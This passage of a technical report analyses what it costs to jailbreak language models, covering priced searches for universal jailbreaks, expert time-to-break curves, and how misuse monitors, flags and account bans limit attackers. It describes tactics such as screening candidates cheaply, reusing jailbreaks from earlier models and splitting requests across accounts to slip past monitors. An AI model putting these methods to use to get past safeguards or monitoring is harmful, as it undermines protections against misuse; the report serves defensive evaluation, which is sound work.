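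Reasoning also uses compute on every request, including harmless ones. A model with 70 billion parameters uses another 140 TFLOPs for each 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning. Across ten million requests, that adds up to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than half the compute used to pretrain the 1.3-billion-parameter Pythia model. But reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, and a developer can reserve the highest reasoning levels for high-stakes requests.

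### When more reasoning doesn't help

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But this assumes that the attacker sees only the final answer. When the attacker could also read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

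One possible reason is that each extra passage of reasoning may reveal something the attacker wants, so longer reasoning works like extra attempts, even if the final answer is a perfect refusal. The sign of the defender's slope may therefore depend on whether the service shows its reasoning, and a tester should judge all the text a real user could see.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit also varies because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model trained on attacked inputs can recognise what an input contains and use the extra reasoning to apply its rules, whereas a model without that training may gain little. In the paper's experiments, extra compute at answer time consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern.

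If the benefit of reasoning depends on how much adversarial training a model has had, a developer can't measure the value of each separately and add them. Doubling the reasoning might do almost nothing for a weak model but help the same model a lot after some adversarial training. A tester who can vary both should test them in combination, for example three amounts of training with three levels of reasoning, and report the two kinds of compute separately. The combinations matter for the exchange rate because the best use of the next unit of compute depends on how much the developer has already put into each.

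### Better attackers at the same compute

An attacker can gain by switching to a better model as well as by spending more. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied more than 500 pairings of an attacker model with a target model, using attacks that imitate how people find jailbreaks. More capable attackers succeeded more often within 25 attempts, and success dropped once the target was more capable than the attacker.

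A better attacker model can raise attack success a lot even if each attempt improves only slightly in absolute terms. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 4%, the chance of succeeding within 25 attempts rises from 22% to 64%. The FLOP count may not change, because it depends on the number of parameters and tokens, and a new model can be much more skilled than an old one of the same size. Two curves with the same compute axis may therefore describe attackers with very different skill.

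A success curve goes out of date as attacker models improve, even if the target stays the same. A developer might release a model that is more capable than any publicly available attacker model, and a year later attackers may have caught up. The extra compute that went into the model's safeguards could then seem not to have been worthwhile. Testers should report the attacker model and the date with every curve, and repeat the test with newer attackers for as long as the target is in use.

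If a new target model takes twice as much compute to attack as its predecessor, part of the improvement may come from its wider lead over an old attacker model. Testing both targets with the newest available attacker gives a more useful comparison. Ideally, the tester would use two attackers of different strength to see how quickly the new target's advantage shrinks as the attacker gets stronger.

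### From small models to current systems

No one seems to have published curves of attacker compute against defender compute for the leading models of 2026. The AI Security Leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research organisation, compares companies' safeguards under attack, but it can't show how much compute each company used for defence or how much protection doubling that compute would add. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the Pythia experiments, as having been fairly pessimistic until recently about defences against catastrophic misuse. Slopes measured on small models may not reliably predict how well a company can protect a complete system.

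Small open models are still useful for developing the method because researchers can train dozens of versions, control both the attacker's and the defender's compute budgets, and repeat the attack from scratch each time. Some broad patterns also appear in models of very different sizes. Attack success rose smoothly with compute across the Pythia and Qwen models, and longer reasoning with hidden steps helped both OpenAI's o1 models and smaller open ones resist attacks.

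The numbers are much less likely to carry over. The largest model in the Pythia and Qwen experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were classification tasks. Halder and colleagues found that even the shape of the curve differed between small models and a stronger one. A commercial system also has filters and account monitoring, which may still block an attacker who gets past the model's training. Applying a slope of, say, 0.5 from a small model to such a system would be little more than a guess.

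Developers could measure the slope themselves by running the same attack on checkpoints from different stages of safety training. Outside testers usually can't get those checkpoints, but they can often choose between reasoning levels on a public model. They could measure at least part of the trade-off for a current system by running one adaptive attack at each level with the same budget and logging the reasoning tokens.

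## Pricing a reusable jailbreak in money and expert time

An attacker who wants one harmful answer can stop at the first success, but finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests, means testing candidates many times. Suppose an attacker has a large stock of candidate jailbreaks. The average candidate works on 5% of requests, and one in 100 is universal. At 5 cents an attempt, getting an answer to one typical request takes about 20 attempts, or $1. Testing candidates on 100 requests each until one proves universal takes about 10,000 attempts, or $500. Searching for a universal jailbreak therefore saves money for an attacker with thousands of questions, but not for one with three.

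Reusable jailbreaks matter most for long tasks. OpenAI says in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that costs rise exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. The exponential growth holds if one failure ruins the whole task. With 50 turns and a 90% chance of success at each, about one run in 190 would finish. But if the attacker can retry a failed turn, the same task takes about 56 attempts in total, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of turns.

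A price for breaking a model also means little without a definition of a break, and people disagree about what counts as a serious one. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. According to the security company F5, Anthropic objected that a model used by hundreds of millions of people shouldn't be recalled over a narrow, non-universal jailbreak of a kind that affects every deployed model. In a similar dispute, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

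### Screening and confirming candidates

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI have made the most detailed attempt to price a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, and others change its form or add pressure on the model. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand.

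They tested these candidates on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each candidate first faced eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least four in a domain, it went on to 24 new requests there. If it succeeded on at least half of those, it went on to the domain's full set of 72. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal in that domain.

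To estimate what this search would cost an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues use a simpler procedure with two stages. The attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. Each survivor then gets 95 more, for a total of 103, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × 95] × n × r

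where c is the price of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the screen, n is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before one passes, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. In the example above, if 5% of candidates survive, the average falls to 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 requests per candidate. With n = 100 and no correction, the price drops from about $500 to $64.

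The sample size of 103 comes from a standard formula. It is large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. Those error rates require a pass mark of about 85 successes. Timm and colleagues set it at 78, which a jailbreak that works exactly 75% of the time would reach in about half of such samples. Their attacker is therefore less certain of the result than a sample of 103 would allow. The sample is also hypothetical, since each domain has only 72 requests.

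The correction r raises the price when the successful candidates are similar. To measure the similarity of each pair, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques both use by the number that either uses, leaving out techniques that every candidate has. If every pair among ten equally good jailbreaks has a similarity of one half, r is 5.5. It is hard to see why the attacker should pay 5.5 times as much, though. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who draws at random finds the first one equally fast whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one patch.

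### What the July 2026 tests found

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting each one once even if it worked in several domains. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the money spent on each model by the number found gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These widely quoted figures are averages over a search that continued after its first success, and they aren't calculated with the formula.

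The formula gives separate prices for each domain, with and without the screen:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | none found | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
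| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | none found | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

For chemical requests to Grok, screening makes the search seven times cheaper. That implies an average of about 15 requests per candidate instead of 103, so roughly 7% of candidates must have passed the screen. Screening can't make the search more than about 13 times cheaper, because every candidate still needs its first eight requests.

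The price depends as much on the method of calculation as on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a price of $24 for cyber requests to Grok, the simple average for that domain. For the same model and kind of request, the formula gives $206 with screening and $954 without.

Timm and colleagues also varied the settings. Grok's median price over the five domains was $122 with a screen of three requests, $164 with eight and $323 with 30, since a long screen wastes money on hopeless candidates. A stricter or looser confirmation test moved all the prices up or down together. Grok remained the cheapest to break at every setting, followed by Gemini.

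An average price also implies a success-budget curve. If every candidate has the same chance of being universal, an attacker who spends B when the average price is A succeeds with a probability of about

1 − e^(−B/A)

If the average cost of a success is $102 and each dollar spent has the same chance of producing one, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding with $50, 63% with $102 and 95% with $300. A developer who treats $102 as the minimum an attacker needs would overlook the more than one in three attackers who succeed with about half that.

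FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out, but no later edition with prices seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Other tests cover newer models in different units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which for chemical misuse was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure can be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak, which depends on how often one jailbreak works across many requests.

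### Testing the $14,200 floor

For every model and domain in which the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give the price as more than $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would need to spend at least that much to find it.

The figure comes from the rule of three. After no successes in 1,000 random candidates, the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool is probably below 0.3%, so a random search would need at least 333 candidates on average. The 95% confidence applies to that average, not to what any one attacker pays. If the share were exactly 0.3%, 63% of attackers would find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200, and 10% would find one for less than $1,500. At that share, the pool of 100 million combinations would still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

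The floor is also $14,200 for all four models, with and without screening, although under the formula it should vary with both. The models' prices per attempt differ, and an attacker who screens needs only about eight requests for each candidate that fails early. The $14,200 figure fits an attacker who doesn't screen and pays about 41 cents an attempt. At that price, screening would lower the floor to about $1,100.

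The floor would be even lower for biological requests to Grok. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650 and included at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, the floor would be around $3,100 without screening and $240 with it.

This undermines the claim that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold, which compares Grok's $58 average with the $14,200 floor, two numbers from different calculations. Without screening, Grok's median price is $925, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 15 times as much to break by random search. The ranking is much better supported, because 63 successes in 1,000 against none can't be luck.

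Random search is also a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay. Of the 500 candidates the red-teamer put together, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. On Gemini, a skilled attacker would therefore need about two candidates instead of 56. The attacker would spend almost nothing on the model and would mainly need expert time, which the dollar figures leave out.

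The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about the two stronger models, since the red-teamer's candidates didn't break them either. If expert guidance multiplies the share of universal jailbreaks at least 12-fold on these models too, as it did on Grok, then finding none in 500 guided candidates implies that they make up less than about 0.05% of the random pool. A purely random search would then cost at least six times the stated floor.

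### Successes the judge missed

The automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample of 600 responses that people had checked. These misses matter because each candidate jailbreak got only one attempt per request and needed a 75% success rate. They would matter little if an attack got many attempts at each request. If the misses are independent, a jailbreak that actually works on 75% of requests will appear to work on 57%, and it would have to work on 98% to appear to reach 75%.

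In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would appear to work on only 67% of requests and usually fail the test. This may partly explain why the search found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models, but it probably isn't the whole reason. On the older Grok 4.3, ten of the red-teamer's candidates passed the biology test, so the judge must miss far fewer successes with some jailbreaks than with others. The companies' filters also blocked most unmodified biology requests before the model could answer.

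Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses don't affect the comparison between models, because its miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But the rate for the Claude and GPT models is unknown, because final review found no real successes among the 200 responses sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (100 each). The judge's reported successes are more trustworthy, since it wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failures.

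### Attackers who adapt or borrow

FAR.AI's test leaves out attacks that learn from the target's responses, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters a great deal for estimating the minimum price of a jailbreak, since the boundary-point searches described earlier cost only about 2% of $14,200, though they targeted older systems and used accounts that were exempt from bans.

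OpenAI had the AI Security Institute attack GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before launch. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. They worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. As they worked, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI's result is therefore best read as the price of finding a universal jailbreak with one toolkit, and the announcement describes it as "not a certificate of safety".

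Finding a reusable jailbreak may cost nothing. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testers should try jailbreaks that worked on a model's predecessors before paying for a search.

### Expert hours

The AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its requirement is strict. The jailbreak has to extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best-known comparison, between two models released six months apart, and Davies and The Decoder add others:

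| Target | Requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological; other harms | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
| Two companies' models | Not specified | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |

The 40-fold rise mentioned earlier comes from the first two rows, which cover different tasks. Finding and applying an attack that was already public took 10 minutes, while inventing a new one took seven hours. The rise is still progress, because the public attack presumably no longer worked, but it doesn't show that inventing jailbreaks became 40 times harder.

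The third row shows why a single time can't represent a whole model. Companies put most of their safeguard effort into biology, and Davies found that jailbreaking the same model for other harmful requests took about a thirtieth of the time. Davies calls time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one small team that had spent two years attacking such systems.

GPT-5.5 is a useful check on the dollar prices because both FAR.AI and the institute tested it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak by random or guided search, but the institute found one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $900 of labour. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and that the institute couldn't verify the final version, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the system the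 public used.

### Red-team hours and bounties

Developers often report how much effort went into attacking their own models. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 per hour, that would cost more than $700,000. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month.

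The best jailbreak from the automated search barely affected the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none.

The $700,000 covers OpenAI's search for many jailbreaks, so it isn't the price of breaking GPT-5.6, for which an attacker needs only one. The institute's experts also found theirs in hours. A large red-teaming effort is evidence that the developer has found and fixed many vulnerabilities, but readers can use it to measure an attacker's cost only if the report includes when testers found each jailbreak and what they could see.

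An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong. People who could break the safeguard may not have heard of the prize, or may think the jailbreak is worth more to them unpublished. The prize may also be too small to pay for the work. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the prizes came to less than $40 per participant, which must have covered only a small part of the labour for anyone who tried seriously. A developer will learn much more by raising the prize in steps and recording how many people try and for how long.

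The total hours worked are more informative than the prize. If every hour in the 3,700-hour test of Constitutional Classifiers had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the single success gives a best estimate of 3,700 hours per jailbreak, with a 95% interval from about 660 hours to nearly 150,000. The estimate also averages over beginners and experts, and experts may need only a small fraction of that time.

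### Drawing the curve when some testers fail

A time-to-break curve shows the share of testers who have found a universal jailbreak after a given number of hours. The curve is harder to draw when some testers give up or run out of time. Leaving them out makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, but counting someone who stopped after two hours as if they had tried for ten and failed makes it look stronger.

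Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which also works here. Each time someone breaks a safeguard, the tester divides the number of people who succeeded at that moment by the number still working just before it. Subtracting each result from one gives the share who did not succeed, and multiplying these shares together gives the share of safeguards still unbroken.

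In this invented example, eight experts each attack a separate copy of a system for up to 10 hours. Four succeed, after 1, 3, 4 and 8 hours. One leaves after 2 hours and another after 5, and the last two are still trying when the test ends.

| Hour | What happens | Still working just before | Unbroken afterwards | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One succeeds | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | One leaves | 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
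| 3 | One succeeds | 6 | 87.5% × 5/6 = 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 4 | One succeeds | 5 | 72.9% × 4/5 = 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | One leaves | 4 | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 8 | One succeeds | 3 | 58.3% × 2/3 = 38.9% | 61.1% |
| 10 | Test ends | 2 | 38.9% | 61.1% |

The curve passes 50% at eight hours, so that is the median time to break. Averaging only the four successes would have given four hours. The curve stops at ten hours, so the test can't show whether the last two experts would have succeeded within another hour or never.

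With eight people, the 95% interval for the share broken by hour eight is very wide, from about 28% to 94%. A published time from a single team, like those in the institute's table, is one draw from a distribution that could be just as wide.

The method assumes that the people who left early were as likely to succeed as those who stayed. That will often be wrong, since testers tend to leave when they are stuck. Calculating both extremes shows how much this matters. The final share is 4/8, or 50%, if neither of the two who left would have succeeded within ten hours, and 6/8, or 75%, if both would have.

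The experts also have to work separately. If they share notes, one person's discovery can produce several breaks within minutes, and the curve then describes the group rather than individual experts. Novices and experts need separate curves too, because a combined curve depends mostly on how many of each took part.

A developer may care more about whether any attacker succeeds than about the typical attacker. In the example, one expert has a 42% chance of success within four hours. If five such experts work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.583⁵, or 93%.

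## Counting the chance that the attacker is noticed

In the earlier example, screening cut the search for a universal jailbreak to about 1,275 attempts, which cost $64. A provider that monitors its service can also flag any attempt that looks like misuse. If it flagged 5% of the attempts, the attacker would collect about 64 flags. If it closed each account at the fifth flag, the attacker would need 13 accounts, which might be much harder to get than $64.

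Flags can lead to human review, restricted service or a ban, which is one reason He and colleagues treat calls to the target as scarce. The curves so far assume that the attacker can always make another attempt. If a ban can stop the attacker, the curve may level off well below 100%, even if every request would eventually succeed given enough attempts.

### A race between success and flags

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p and fails but raises a flag with probability d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed. An attempt that both succeeds and raises a flag counts as a success, because the attacker already has the answer.

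The unnoticed failures only prolong the race. The first attempt that ends any other way is a success with probability p/(p + d) and a flag with probability d/(p + d). If the provider ends access at the r-th flag, the attacker fails only when r flags come before any success. So

P(success before the r-th flag) = 1 − (d/(p + d))^r

The attacker may also have a limited number of attempts. The chance that N attempts bring neither a success nor a flag is (1 − p − d)^N. In all other cases something has ended the race, and if one flag is enough to end access,

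P(success within N attempts, before any flag) = p/(p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)^N]

This table uses p = 0.01 and d = 0.05:

| Attempts allowed | 10 | 50 | 100 | 400 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | 39% | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Access ends at the 1st flag | 8% | 16% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Access ends at the 5th flag | 10% | 39% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Access ends at the 25th flag | 10% | 39% | 63% | 98% | 99% |

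The last row could describe an attacker with five accounts and five flags on each, if the provider doesn't realise that the accounts belong to one person. At 10 attempts the four rows are almost the same, so a short test wouldn't show most of the value of monitoring. By 400 attempts, their success rates range from 17% to 98%.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of p to d. Lowering p only delays the attacker on an unmonitored model, but with monitoring it also lowers the ceiling. If p falls to 0.001 and d stays at 0.05, the ceiling falls from 17% to 2% for one flag, from 60% to 9% for five, and from 99% to 39% for 25. Refusal training and monitoring therefore strengthen each other, and testing either one alone understates their combined effect.

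An attacker who needs several answers from the same accounts is much less likely to succeed, because flags add up across requests. With p and d at their original values and a limit of five flags, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one answer but only a 0.9% chance of getting five. Raising the limit to 25 flags increases the chance of getting five to 54%. These figures assume that every answer requires a new search. If the attacker finds a reusable jailbreak that the monitor doesn't recognise, the search raises nearly all the flags, and later requests may raise none.

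### Counting flagged queries separately

Researchers worked on this problem for image classifiers before they did so for language models. Debenedetti and colleagues, who proposed counting flagged queries separately, write the attacker's cost as

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. They estimated the two costs from the rules of social networks. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in one album. They concluded that a flagged query costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

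An existing attack on a commercial detector of sexual images needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version designed to raise fewer flags needed 311 queries, with 79 flagged. The new version needs 38% more queries, but its total cost under the cost formula is lower once a flag costs about as much as one ordinary query. If the seventh flag ends an account, the old attack uses up 25 accounts and the new one 12, though Facebook's first restriction lasted only a day.

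The best attack can depend on how much a flag harms the attacker compared with an extra query. For another type of attack, the versions with the fewest flags needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, so they would make sense only where a flag did far more harm than an extra query. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the number of flags and the total number of queries, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

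A provider can also look for patterns across queries that seem harmless one by one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that automated attacks on image classifiers send long runs of nearly identical pictures. Their detector stores each user's recent queries and compares every new one with the 50 most similar. If the average difference is too small, it reports an attack and the provider cancels the account. They measured the strength of the defence by the number of detections before the attack succeeded, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose:

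| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, adapted to the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, so it caught the unmodified attacks almost as soon as it could. The adapted attack, the most effective one Chen and colleagues found, still lost 97 accounts for a single misclassified picture. They estimated that this picture would cost about $20 in fees without the defence. Getting it without triggering any detection would cost about $1,500.

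The race formula doesn't fit attacks like these, because a search keeps its progress from one account to the next. An attacker with ten accounts would probably be far from finished, while one with 150 would have a good chance of succeeding. The chance of success therefore stays near zero through many flags and then climbs steeply. Searches for universal jailbreaks should behave similarly. Davies and colleagues suggest that a provider might detect their search by monitoring requests in batches, though safeguards that judge one exchange at a time would struggle to prevent it.

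### What happens after a flag

In the simple model, access ends at once, but real enforcement is usually slower. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access. It can also block an individual user when it is confident of a violation.

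Delay can undo much of the benefit of a strict rule. Suppose the provider acts on the first flag, but the ban takes effect only after L more attempts. The ceiling becomes

1 − d/(p + d) × (1 − p)^L

With the usual values of p and d, the attacker's chance of success rises from 17% to 25% if L is 10, to about 70% if L is 100, and to 99.9% if L is 700. Bans may therefore give little protection against someone who makes 100 attempts a day if the provider reviews flags only once a week, though filters still block individual requests in the meantime. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend a short delay before a ban, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. In one of their schemes, the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries, which is worth accepting to keep the detector's workings secret.

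Some bans are temporary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a limit on access that can last seven days after suspicious activity passes a threshold. If every flag brought a week's suspension and the attacker waited out each one, the suspensions would not cap the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. The attacker would collect an average of d/p = 5 flags before succeeding, so the suspensions would add about five weeks. That delay could stop someone with a deadline, but it is more natural to measure this safeguard by the time it adds than by a probability of success.

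Flags also tend to come in clusters. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of attempts at half of the requests and never flags attempts at the rest. The average is still 5%, but if one flag ends access, the ceiling rises from 17% to 55%, because the attacker is never flagged on the other half of the requests. With a limit of 25 flags, the ceiling falls slightly, from 99% to 95%. To calculate either figure, testers need the flag rate for each request, not just the average.

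Clustering can also work against the attacker. In some versions of its products, OpenAI tells users that their conversations have "multiple flags", and whether a notice appears can depend on recent activity in the account. If the chance of a flag rises from 5% to 25% per attempt after the first flag, the ceiling for a limit of five flags falls from 60% to 29%. Not every signal counts towards a ban, though. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

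When people can download a model, the provider doesn't see their attempts, so d is zero in the formula and the ceiling is 100% for any request with some chance of breaking. Chen and colleagues say their detector is no use once an attacker has the model's weights. A company that releases a model's weights should therefore use the unmonitored curve for that model, even if the hosted version has excellent monitoring.

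### Monitoring accounts and groups of accounts

Monitors for language models have a harder task than the image detector, because an attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detection improves when a monitor judges a user's history instead of single prompts. The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

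The classifier Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.60 on single prompts from divided projects, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only to 0.79, but raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. Judging prompts together therefore helped, at least with a model that can connect them. But when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic, the false-positive rate rose considerably for every detector.

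An attacker may also spread a project over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case. A standard monitor first scores each conversation with an AI agent. The system then groups similar conversations from different accounts, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

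They hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

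Both monitors did worse as the harmless traffic grew, which matters because real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A monitor may also catch a campaign only after the attacker has most of the answers. The standard monitor caught 68.3% of campaigns, and its delay in nearly the slowest cases was 37.2 harmful steps. At a setting that caught 85.0%, the new monitor reduced that delay to 25.4 steps, so an attacker could still sometimes take about 25 steps before the first refusal.

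Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack in different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often when it had seen more related activity in other sessions. This is a strong reason not to treat flags as independent across accounts. Five accounts that are each allowed five flags may be much less useful than a single allowance of 25 flags to an attacker who uses the same method on all five.

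A provider can infer only so much from the requests alone. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when a provider can't link an attacker's accounts, none of ten monitoring policies stopped attacks divided among those accounts without wrongly denying more than 1% of similar harmless requests. The number of flags an attacker can tolerate then depends mainly on how hard it is to open another account. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since according to its *Our commitment to community safety*, a ban may extend to the same user's other accounts and include steps to stop them from opening new ones.

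### Ordinary users who lose access

If monitors never flagged harmless users, a provider could reach a very low ceiling by banning everyone at the first flag. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of harmless queries and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. They estimated the false-positive rate by sending unrelated pictures in random order. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a harmless user might well send a series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera.

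Even 0.1% is a lot on a large service. Suppose a million ordinary users each make 200 requests a month. The chance that a user gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. In the second row of this table, 10,000 of the users do work that resembles misuse, such as security research, and the monitor flags 2% of their requests:

| False-flag rate | Banned at the 1st flag | Banned at the 5th flag |
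|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for everyone | 181,000 | 2 |
| 2% for 10,000 users, 0.1% for the rest | 189,000 | 3,700 |

In the first row, banning users at their fifth flag appears to affect almost no harmless users. In the second, the same rule bans 3,700 of them, nearly all from the group whose work resembles misuse. If it also caught 100 real attackers, about 97% of the bans would fall on harmless users. The provider could raise the limit again, but that would also give attackers more attempts before they are banned.

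The period over which flags count matters just as much. The users in the first row would each make 2,400 requests in a year. If flags never expired, about 96,000 of those users would reach five false flags in that time, compared with two users in a month. Saying that a provider bans people "after five flags" is therefore incomplete without the period.

The cross-account monitor, at its false positive rate of 1.47%, would be unsuitable for automatic bans. Someone who had 50 harmless conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one refusal. A single refusal is a minor nuisance, though, so a provider can accept many more errors when blocking requests than when closing accounts.

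Some users can lose access because of someone else's requests. OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to attach an identifier to each of their users. If a company doesn't, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole company over suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI also acknowledges in its guide that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

Published ban figures show the scale of enforcement but not its accuracy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic banned another 1.45 million in the second half. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures aren't counts of attackers, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from an unsupported location (*Safeguards warnings and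 appeals*).

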